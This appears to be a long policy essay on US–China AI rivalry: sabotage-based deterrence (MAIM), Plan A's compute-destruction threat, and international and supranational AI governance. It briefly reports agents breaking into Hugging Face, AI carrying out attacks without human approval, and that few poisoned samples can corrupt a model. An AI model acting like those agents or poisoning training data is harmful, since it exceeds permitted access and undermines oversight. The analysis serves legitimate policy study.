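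A rival also needs to know what to look for. The main proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation without human researchers. David Abecassis, who later helped draft the treaty with the 16-chip limit, objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that each new model takes over only a little more of the research, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. A model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too.

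Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point about attacks on a power grid, which everyone would recognise as hostile. A vague line is harder to apply to AI research, because a company can cross it through its ordinary work.

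When Amodei warned of recursive self-improvement in September 2026, Beijing did not publicly threaten to stop the work. People were still directing the research, so the companies had not clearly crossed the proposers' line. Even so, the episode fits Abecassis's account better than the proposers'.

Whether the threat of sabotage works also depends on how fast AI progresses. If capabilities grow slowly, the country behind can keep up and has little reason to attack, but if they jump within days, it has no time to attack. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney thinks MAIM is most plausible between these extremes, when an intelligence explosion takes months to years. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections fall in this range.

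### Can they disable it?

Large data centres are easy targets. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) describes a site in Indiana, built by Amazon for Anthropic, that has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the size and heat output of such sites make them hard to put underground.

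States have already attacked data centres. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages and showed that cheap weapons can put expensive computers out of action. But the sites were in small Gulf states, not on the territory of a nuclear power, and their loss did not stop anyone from developing AI.

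As Mazarr restates the objection, stopping AI development in the United States or China would mean hitting hundreds of AI-related targets in the country's homeland, which neither rival could do to the other without using nuclear weapons. The objection originally appeared in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND critique by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, in March 2025.

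Cyberattacks are less provocative but also less thorough. A company can restore a corrupted training run from an earlier saved copy. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. Poisoning the training data may take less effort. Help Net Security cites research in which the number of bad samples needed to corrupt a model stayed nearly constant however much data the developers used.

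Even a very successful strike might not delay a country for long. Suppose its stock of AI chips doubles every six months, as compute does in Gan's example, and an attack destroys 90% of it. If new chips keep arriving on schedule and the country has somewhere to run them, the stock will return to its previous size in about five and a half months. If the attacker destroys 90% again each time the stock recovers, the second recovery will take a little over three months and the third less than two and a half, because deliveries keep growing.

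Destroying chip factories would cause a longer delay, but most of the factories that make the best chips are in Taiwan. China would have to attack Taiwan to stop American AI this way, and the United States would destroy its own main supply of chips if it attacked those factories to stop Chinese AI.

In the war games Abecassis had seen by April 2025, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects in secret. This slowed both sides, but he had never seen spying, cyberattacks or even air strikes halt AI development in any of these games. He admits that the sample was small.

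A more recent mathematical model supports the same conclusion. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation produces the most economic growth but both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse and loss of control. Mutual sabotage can therefore be stable without restraining either country, since each may accept the damage and carry on.

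### Would they do it, and could they stop there?

Delaney lists the options roughly in order of severity, from cyberattacks to unattributed sabotage, assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and finally nuclear detonations that would destroy electronics across a continent. Each step would damage the rival's AI more than the last and carry a greater risk of war.

He then estimates the chance that such attacks would delay American AI by at least six months:

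| Step in the argument | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China attacks | 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down | 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

These are one researcher's guesses, and the total is sensitive to them. Adding ten percentage points to each step raises the total to 39%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15%. A 25% chance is too high for military planners to ignore but too low to rely on for safety.

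A country threatened with sabotage can also make threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, considers the same choice from the American side in a report on what to do if China gets AGI first. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. In the passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he describes bombing as the final and most dangerous option, though the headline makes him sound eager for war.

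Rehman and his co-authors also doubt that sabotage would deter a country even if the threat were credible. The country loses its project whether it halts or is attacked, so it may as well press on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that pressing on is more expensive, because the country must spend heavily on protection, and that threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push it towards safer ones. Their reply is strongest if the attacker can credibly threaten something beyond the project. But Abecassis points out that attacking other targets would make a fairly contained form of deterrence much more dangerous.

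A government might still attack a rival's AI program. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes an exercise in which players represent governments and AI companies. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying its system. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot compete in AI any other way. A standoff acceptable to the US and China might therefore not be acceptable to Russia.

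To keep a conflict limited, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend agreeing on how serious different attacks are, so that a government can start with a small one and leave time for talks. They also want data centres built far from cities. But small attacks work only on projects with imperfect security. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this requires an awkward balance, with security good enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a model but poor enough for a rival state to watch the project and sabotage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI made projects very resistant to covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missiles.

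Secret sabotage could also damage the new AI incident channel. If a Chinese cyberattack caused an American system to malfunction and Washington asked about it, Beijing would have to confess, lie or say nothing.

### Making attacks less useful

RAND researchers suggest the opposite approach. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to protect, disperse and back up their computing so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, along with defences against AI-enabled weapons, and does not try to slow AI down.

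Under MAIM, making data centres resilient to sabotage would look like preparing to bid for dominance. Mazarr is less worried because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, none of which would give one country complete control. If he's right, there is little need to threaten sabotage. But if one country could pull far ahead within months, resilient data centres would also protect its lead.

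### Plan A's mutual threat

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would enforce a treaty with a similar threat, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". As Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other. If either country caught the other cheating, it could stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

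This solves some of MAIM's problems. Inspections would replace much of the guesswork, the treaty would define a violation, and each side would have agreed in advance to leave its computers exposed. Withholding a message is also a smaller step than firing a missile, so the first response should be easier to order.

Forethought worries most that Plan A lets computing power keep growing while it holds software back. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If one side cheated, the other might have only hours to detect it and destroy the data centres, and the cheating side might already have disabled the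 chips' shutdown mechanism.

The country that was cheated might also decide not to act. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. Both countries would be left with the chips they had in storage. The United States would have ten times as many, so China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. Each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots to prevent a quick recovery, which Forethought expects would mean destroying most of the physical economy. China would attack only if it feared an uncontrolled intelligence explosion more than economic ruin and a weaker position.

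Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the attack without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would conflict with the principle Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, that humans should be involved in major military operations. A third AI power would create another problem. If some of Europe's data centres were within American reach and others only within Chinese reach, Washington would have to trust Beijing to destroy the others.

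Forethought would rather limit chips first and let software improve slowly. Although new software is more likely to leak to secret projects, governments can add chips later much more easily than they can persuade anyone to destroy them.

### What an agreement would add

The US and China could begin sabotaging each other's AI projects without a treaty, but on present evidence this would probably slow both down only for a while and leave them racing, at a real risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja don't claim much more for minimal forms of MAIM. They say these forms need no new treaty but more stable ones include verification and enforcement, and they hope fear of sabotage will push governments to accept inspections.

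Abecassis considers this argument circular. A government would threaten sabotage to get inspections, but it needs inspections to know when sabotage is justified. It could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, though that would widen the conflict, or the two governments could agree to some inspections first. He favours drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which both sides can see. Limits on chips would also make an attack's effects last longer, because the victim could not replace its losses as quickly.

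An agreement may need some threat behind it, and the ability to cause a short delay could help. In Gan's main example, a two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme shortens the workable pause by eight months. A cyberattack that delayed the cheating country by the same two months would restore those eight months, provided inspectors found the cheating in time and the attack did not start a war.

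## What could international bodies for AI do?

The international bodies for AI that exist in December 2026 collect evidence, host debates, compare tests or spread the technology. No international body has inspectors for AI, which an agreement that relies on inspections would need. None can enter an AI company's offices, demand its data or stop a training run.

### The UN's panel and Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates (EIN Presswire, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026). They serve as individuals and don't represent their governments. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reports that the first full one is due in 2027. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) says the panel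 included only findings with broad scientific support. Even so, its co-chair Maria Ressa said that no expert could promise that the most advanced systems would follow instructions.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting at which all 193 UN members have an equal seat. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, called for an inclusive system of governance. The session had no power to bind anyone. Among the more than 1,500 organisations and individuals that sent in views beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A forum of governments is therefore likely to spend more time on access to AI than on slowing it down. The UN also limited both bodies to non-military AI, which excludes much of what Washington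 and Beijing fear from each other.

### China's organisation and the institutes

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Vietnam and Brunei signed on 31 July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), and 38 countries had signed by 12 August. No member of the G7 or the European Union has joined.

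China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reports that Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, but it is unclear whether the agreement itself was in force by then. WAICO has nevertheless met in Beijing for what the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls its first summit.

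Anna Sytnik, a Russian adviser on the BRICS group of emerging economies, sets out the organisation's terms in Коммерсантъ. Each member has one vote on a council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The organisation may deal only with civilian AI and settles disputes by consultation. Annual dues, joint projects and voluntary gifts from states, companies or individuals can fund it. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI, none of which would limit what a Chinese laboratory may build.

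The third arrangement is a network of government institutes that test AI models. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Commission. The network has no authority over companies, and its members vary widely in resources. Britain's institute, probably the best funded, has had about £66 million a year. The British and American institutes can do useful work together, as their joint assessment of Kimi K3 showed. China is not a member, but it launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment studied the association as a sign that Chinese experts were discussing catastrophic risks more concretely.

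| Body | Members | American position | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from 37 countries | Voted against it | Supports it |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Little interest | Active |
| WAICO | 38 founding countries | Drafted a letter warning partners off | Founder and host |
| Institute network | Nine countries and the European Commission | Founding member | Outside, with its own counterpart |

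### Shared facts

A scientific panel could influence whether governments race by changing what they believe about the danger. In the worked example from the models of AI races, suppose both governments think a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good. If they believe each racer adds a 5% risk of catastrophe, each will race whatever the other does. If evidence persuades them that the figure is 15%, each will pause whatever the other does, so neither needs to inspect the other. Evidence that the risk is lower than they feared would push them towards racing.

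The usual model for an international body that establishes shared facts about AI is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Its first report, in 1990, gave negotiators a common starting point for the 1992 climate convention. But carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60%, because agreeing on the facts did not remove each country's reasons to burn fuel. Shared facts could do more for AI, because a government that loses control of its own AI is harmed by it, whereas most of the damage from a country's emissions falls on other countries.

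Time is the main obstacle. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel wrote its first report in three months, while the IPCC takes years. But companies hold the most important evidence, and the panel can't compel them to share it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month the report came out.

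McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, adds that the panel's questions are partly political, since someone has to decide what counts as a risk or an opportunity. The winner's advantage is also partly a political question, and in most of the models it matters as much as the risk of catastrophe. Scientists can estimate how fast capabilities are growing, but not whether Beijing could tolerate an American lead.

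### Trust in compliance

An international inspectorate would deter cheating by making it easier to catch. If each side were willing to hold back as long as the other did, inspections could also reassure each that the other was doing so.

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An exact copy of the IAEA would be a poor fit, because its mandatory inspections apply only to countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency with similar rules could require access to a data centre in Brazil but could visit one in Texas only by invitation. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a better model, because the United States and China both accept the same inspections as other member states.

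The main advantage of an international staff over direct inspections by the two governments would be discretion. If inspectors worked for the agency and told governments only whether a site had passed, each side would learn less about the other's secrets, which would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman identified. But governments can infiltrate such a staff, as the CIA did in Iraq. Recruitment would also be difficult, because companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading models, and many other countries can't evaluate those models on their own.

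An international agency can do a lot before its treaty takes effect, as the organisation that monitors nuclear tests has done. The 1996 test-ban treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified it. The organisation has still built about 300 monitoring facilities, which detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Its members receive the data directly, so they don't have to rely on the United States to tell them what happened. An AI agency could likewise train staff and test equipment before any limit on AI existed. Its job would be harder, though, because a training run doesn't cause tremors that other countries can detect, as an underground nuclear test does.

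### A shared prize

A joint laboratory would reduce the winner's advantage. In Tan's model, a country has no reason to deploy first if the leader and the follower benefit equally. If the United States and China owned the most advanced system together, neither could use it to dominate the other without first breaking up the partnership.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the example most people give. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954 because none of them could afford the largest accelerators alone. Its convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. The United States never became a member but contributed $531 million to the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012.

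Very little of CERN's model carries over to AI. Particle physics offered no quick military or commercial gain, so governments gave up nothing important by sharing it. CERN's annual budget is about $1.5 billion, little more than Anthropic has committed to pay SpaceX each month for computing power. The United States and China can each afford to continue without the other, and publishing the results of joint work would help every secret project.

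ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is a closer parallel because the United States, China and Russia are all partners. They signed the agreement in 2006, along with the European Union, Japan, India and South Korea, and have stayed in it even though relations between them have become much worse. But ITER has yet to begin operating, and no partner expects it to bring a sudden advantage. Governments may be willing to share a technology mainly when they don't expect it to give them a decisive advantage.

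A joint AI laboratory would also have to replace the national ones, because otherwise each country could use what it learned there to race ahead at home. But whichever country housed the joint laboratory's computers might then seize them. The same danger led planners in 1946 to propose spreading atomic plants among several countries.

### A price for racing

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting minimum standards for civilian AI. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or to sell those countries chips and other inputs for AI.

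The threat of losing foreign markets could restrain even a government that isn't worried about catastrophe. In the worked example with the loss from catastrophe set at 1, a country gets 0.70 by racing against a pausing rival and 0.50 by pausing. If losing foreign markets reduced its payoff from racing by more than 0.20, it would prefer to pause as long as its rival did. If the reduction were more than about 0.23, it would pause even if its rival raced. A trade penalty worth roughly a quarter of a safe win would therefore be enough. A penalty that large is conceivable if the prize is a large share of the software market, but not if it is lasting dominance over the other country.

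The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, has used this kind of pressure successfully. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks warier of doing business there. In 2021 researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated that being on its "grey list" reduced capital flows into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. Many governments have tightened their laws to get off the list.

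The Financial Action Task Force has been less effective with great powers. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist it, despite Ukraine's requests. Trade restrictions would be hard to enforce against the United States and China because they are too important as markets for most countries to cut them off. Free open-weight models would also weaken the restrictions, since people can download them without going through customs. If WAICO and an American-led group each wrote their own standards, a country that failed to meet one set might still trade with every country that recognised the other.

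### Middle powers

Countries that will not lead in AI could still influence those that do. The Netherlands and Taiwan have near-monopolies on parts of the chip supply chain, South Korea makes most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies essential chemicals. If they sold only to countries that accepted inspections, a country that chose to race would soon run short of new chips.

The countries that supply advanced chips and chipmaking equipment have much less leverage over the United States than over China. All of them rely on American protection, and the Dutch machines contain American parts that are subject to US export rules. These countries already withhold some equipment from China, largely at American urging, but would find it far harder to withhold chips from the United States. A coalition of them could therefore end up restraining only China, which is behind, and Beijing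 would see that as another set of American controls.

Middle powers could instead pool their money and computing to build their own models. They have reason to worry about relying on American or Chinese ones. Washington cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and experts told Axios that erratic decisions about access were hurting its effort to sell American AI abroad. Beijing is also considering limits on foreign access to leading Chinese models, according to The Indian Express' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. But Roussel and colleagues expect that a serious third competitor could make a pause harder to keep. Pooled computing would restrain the race only if the coalition used it to test other countries' models or promised to stay behind the frontier.

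The closest precedent for middle powers acting together on a great-power weapon is the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. At the UN, 122 states voted for it, but no country with nuclear weapons has signed it. The states that voted for it had no control over the supply of warheads, whereas the chip-making countries control the supply of chips that the leading AI countries need. Most of them are reluctant to use that control against an ally.

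### Whose interests do these bodies serve?

The US government objects to the UN's work on AI, which it sees as an attempt at central control. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, notes in *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026) that the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the UN's scientific panel in February 2026, and that American officials prefer to work with "like-minded nations". The newspaper calls this approach a "small-group system" that lets the United States keep the power to set rules.

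The main American group is Pax Silica, launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI. It had 25 signatories by September. The State Department has drafted a letter warning partners that membership "cannot be held alongside" competing initiatives. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that the letter was still unsent in September and did not name China or WAICO, but was clearly aimed at them. Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica and WAICO.

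The letter supports Beijing's complaint, since a group that makes its members choose sides is a tool of competition. Pax Silica also openly aims to reduce reliance on adversaries, and it places no limit on American AI.

WAICO is harder to judge. China has only one vote. If all 38 founders voted, a decision without consensus would need 26 votes, so China could neither pass nor block one alone. But the headquarters is in Shanghai, and Sytnik notes that the agreement doesn't cap any donor's share of the funding or create an independent technical body. Whoever pays for the staff and drafts the standards can have far more influence than one vote would give them. Beijing has also offered 5,000 training places to developing countries and a weather-warning system to 30 of them. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* argues that the organisation doesn't need authority in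 order to shape how the world uses AI.

That influence has limits. Only seven of the eleven BRICS countries have signed, and India, which wants to speak for developing countries itself, has stayed out. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, says in a commentary that WAICO was built to promote Beijing's alternative to rights-based governance, but that China's bid for leadership has so far been more aspirational than effective.

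The charge is weakest against the UN panel. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, so no country can have more than four. A simpler explanation for the American vote is that the United States has the most to lose if every country has an equal voice. According to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, while China has 15%. China gives up less by calling for equality, and it gains friends. Both countries' positions are self-interested, but that doesn't make the panel's findings wrong.

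A fair test of any of these bodies is whether it could ever restrain its sponsor. At present WAICO and Pax Silica both fail.

### What if one leader stays out?

In Xiao and colleagues' collection, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University writes that no framework for governing AI can work without both the United States and China. He is right about limits on frontier AI. A cap on computing that the United States refused to join would cover at most a quarter of the power in those 500 supercomputers. A cap that China refused to join would cover up to 85%, but China could keep training without competition, using computing power equal to a fifth of America's present capacity.

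Other work doesn't need both governments to take part. American scientists can serve on the UN panel whatever their government thinks of it, because its members don't represent governments. The institutes could test Kimi K3 without Beijing joining their network, because its weights are public. The weights of America's best models aren't public, so the other members would lose more from an American withdrawal than they do from China's absence.

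An international body can also spread a norm that a leading power has not accepted, though members may abandon it when they feel threatened. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines never included the United States, Russia or China, yet its members destroyed more than 50 million mines. But in 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia, which had never given up its mines. A country that stopped training frontier models while its main rival continued would face the same pressure to reverse course, probably within months.

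A treaty's limits could become binding only once both the United States and China had ratified it, so that neither would have to hold back alone. Inspectors could train and test their equipment in the meantime. But either country could delay the limits indefinitely by not ratifying, as both have done with the nuclear test ban for thirty years.

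## Would an authority above nation-states end the competition?

An authority above nation-states could overrule the United States or China, which no existing international body can do. Several scholars have argued that dangerous technology makes such an authority necessary, or even inevitable, though they were thinking mainly of nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change.

### Four arguments for a higher authority

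The political scientist Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* that security requires avoiding both anarchy, in which nobody restrains rival states, and hierarchy, in which a ruler restrains everyone else and nobody restrains the ruler. As weapons reach further, people need to avoid both over a larger area. Borders and armies could once protect a state's people, but a missile can now reach any city on Earth in less than an hour. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney (2024) likens states before nuclear weapons to billiard balls, which survive collisions, and states today to eggs. He wants an arrangement that keeps states from colliding, as a carton does for eggs, rather than a bigger state.

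He proposes a union whose constitution would forbid everyone, including the union's own bodies, to hold nuclear weapons ready for use. Members would store the means to rebuild them in fortified sites that all members could monitor, so that rearming would take time. They would also write matching limits into their own constitutions, and any member could leave.

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, expects hierarchy to come anyway. By a world state he means a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. People and states, he argues, want others to recognise them as equals with rights. Without a higher authority they can fight for that recognition, and their weapons become more and more destructive. This pushes the world through five stages:

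1. States recognise no rights in one another.
2. They accept one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. They settle disputes peacefully.
4. They defend one another against attack.
5. They hand over the right to use force.

Wendt calls the last step the hardest to explain, since states that already defend one another seem to need nothing more. He answers that recognition is never secure while a neighbour can withdraw it. Great powers have the least to gain, but he thinks they will join once weaker states and groups have weapons that can threaten them. In 2003 he guessed that this would happen within 100 years.

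Wendt's argument explains why the weak would want enforceable rights better than it explains why the strong would grant them. A great power that felt threatened by small groups could respond with more surveillance and force. The pressure Wendt relies on also depends on dangerous weapons spreading, but the most capable AI might stay in two countries for the years that matter most.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argues that if technology keeps advancing, it may reach a point at which civilisation is almost certain to be devastated unless governments gain far greater powers to prevent it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity. He thinks it unreasonable to be confident that no such technology exists, and lists AI among the possible sources.

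One of Bostrom's examples closely resembles the AI race. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1% chance of ending all life, and that ten more years of study could have settled the question. The project's leaders would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first. An effective global authority could have forbidden the test.

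Bostrom thinks every country would also need extremely effective policing for technologies that let individuals cause mass destruction. AI may or may not be one of them. As long as training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, an authority could concentrate on large data centres, but if a few chips were ever enough, it would have to monitor almost everyone.

In *Children of a Modest Star*, Blake and Gilman start from subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest body able to handle a problem should handle it. They argue that for climate change or pandemics, that body has to cover the whole planet. National governments would remain responsible for economic development and redistribution, and local ones would adapt policies to local conditions. Experts would run each planetary institution and answer to "new forms of democratic publics", which the book's introduction does not describe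 in detail.

Blake and Gilman's book mentions AI only as a possible planetary problem, and the system they propose is less suited to AI than to a virus. In *Roundtable XXVI-24* (Sluga, Dalby and colleagues, 2025), Simon Dalby points out that the book does not discuss national security. Blake and Gilman reply that nobody can deter a virus, but concede that traditional security concerns would not disappear under their system. In an AI race, much of the danger comes from a rival government, which can be deterred but can also cheat.

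| | What the authority would control | Who would hold the means of force |
|---|---|---|
| Deudney | Nuclear weapons and related technology | As far as possible, nobody |
| Wendt | All organised violence | The world state |
| Bostrom | Technologies that could devastate civilisation | The authority, or one dominant superpower |
| Blake and Gilman | One planetary problem per institution | Left open |

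### Coal and steel

The European Coal and Steel Community shows that recent enemies can put the materials of war under a common authority. Its aim, quoted in the European Union's *Schuman declaration May 1950*, was to make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". The High Authority could tax coal and steel companies, fine them and break up cartels. It also had a good claim to democratic consent, with strong majorities in all 11 parliamentary chambers of the six member states, according to Lumen Learning's *European Unification*.

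West Germany and France both gained from the bargain. An international body already controlled how West Germany shared out coal and steel from the Ruhr, its industrial heartland, so the bargain replaced foreign control with rules that also bound France. France gained protection against German cartels that could have hurt its steelmakers. Engelsberg Ideas' *America’s role in the creation of Europe’s postwar prosperity* explains that this protection required a ban on cartels in every member country, including France.

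American power made this much easier. The United States was one of West Germany's occupiers, and its high commissioner, John McCloy, helped the French negotiator Jean Monnet make German steel companies give up coal mines. American forces protected both countries from the Soviet Union, and France from a German revival. West Germany had no army in 1951, so war between France and West Germany was already very unlikely. The Community may have strengthened a peace that American troops had largely secured.

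The members later limited how much authority they would give up. In 1954 the French parliament blocked a treaty to merge the six countries' armies. In 1959, when Europe had too much coal, the High Authority asked for emergency powers to limit production, and the governments refused. Another community, Euratom, gained legal ownership of its members' civilian nuclear material in 1958, but military material was exempt, and France tested a bomb two years later.

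The United States and China have no equivalent protector. To guarantee each one's security against the other, a country would have to be stronger than both. Neither the United States nor China has just lost a war, and neither would escape foreign control by joining a higher authority.

### Ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, at first mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member has joined, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the production and use of the chemicals it originally covered, without an occupying army to enforce the treaty.

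The protocol also has a modest supranational element. If members cannot agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, as long as it includes most of the developing members and most of the others. The decision binds even those who voted against it. But the members have always agreed without a vote, so nobody knows whether a great power would obey after losing one.

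Two incentives encouraged countries to join. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the agreement, or import products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. Richer members set up a fund in 1990 to help developing countries switch away from CFCs. They promised $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

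Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country loses 3 units of value if it joins, and 5 units multiplied by the members' share of world trade if it stays out. When members control a tenth of trade, the country loses only 0.5 by staying out, so it doesn't join. Once they control more than 60%, it does better to join, and each new member increases the loss for countries still outside. Paying a country 1 unit to join lowers the threshold to 40%.

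The same arithmetic suggests that trade limits would be too weak to enforce an AI agreement without the United States. If we use America's 75% share of leading AI computing power as a rough measure of its market share, staying out of such an agreement would cost at most 1.25, well below the cost of 3 for joining. Trade limits worked for ozone partly because the largest economies had already joined the agreement.

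The United States wanted to join the Montreal Protocol because the expected benefits far exceeded the cost. In the late 1980s, the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the agreement would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion if the United States had cut CFCs and no other country had. This matches the case in game-theory models of AI races where the potential catastrophe is so bad that a country pauses whatever its rival does.

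Substitutes kept the cost of giving up CFCs low. DuPont, the largest producer, was already developing them and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and customers didn't care which chemical cooled their refrigerators. AI systems built for one purpose, such as medical diagnosis, could replace some uses of frontier AI. But nobody has a safe substitute for the military or scientific lead that a government might hope to gain from superintelligence.

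Outsiders could also detect cheating by sampling the air, which would not reveal a secret AI training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

### What if the authority became the danger?

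If a world authority became a tyranny, people would have nowhere to flee and nobody outside to help them. Refugees from a national dictatorship can cross a border, and foreign governments can shelter exiles, help the regime's opponents or show its people that life is better elsewhere. Past tyrants also depended on soldiers, clerks and informers, who sometimes refused orders. A government with very capable AI might need far fewer of them, so a world tyranny could last much longer than any before it.

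The authority might become tyrannical even if nobody designed it to be. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, the new rulers might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way to govern. A 1% chance of capture each year compounds to about 63% over a century, and a 0.1% chance to nearly 10%. The risk from an unrestrained AI race also accumulates, so the choice depends on how likely tyranny and an AI disaster each are, which nobody knows, and on whether people could recover from either.

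Democratic consent is hard to arrange on this scale. If every person had an equal vote, the United States would have about 4% of the votes and China about 17%. If every country had one vote, the United States and China would each have about half a percent. Giving both a veto would protect them, but it would also let either one block action against itself, which is what Baruch objected to in 1946.

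If the authority ran the world's most capable AI, the United States and China would also compete to control it. Whoever controlled its appointments, computers or guards might gain the decisive advantage the two countries had been racing for, and the loser would have nothing to fall back on.

Wendt answers the objection that a world state could be tyrannical by arguing that sovereign states already exercise power over foreigners who cannot hold them to account. He cites civilians killed by the United States in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. This is a fair criticism of the present system. He also thinks a despotic world state would be unstable, because its subjects would keep struggling for recognition. That is less reassuring, since an unstable despotism could still last for generations and AI might make rebellion much harder.

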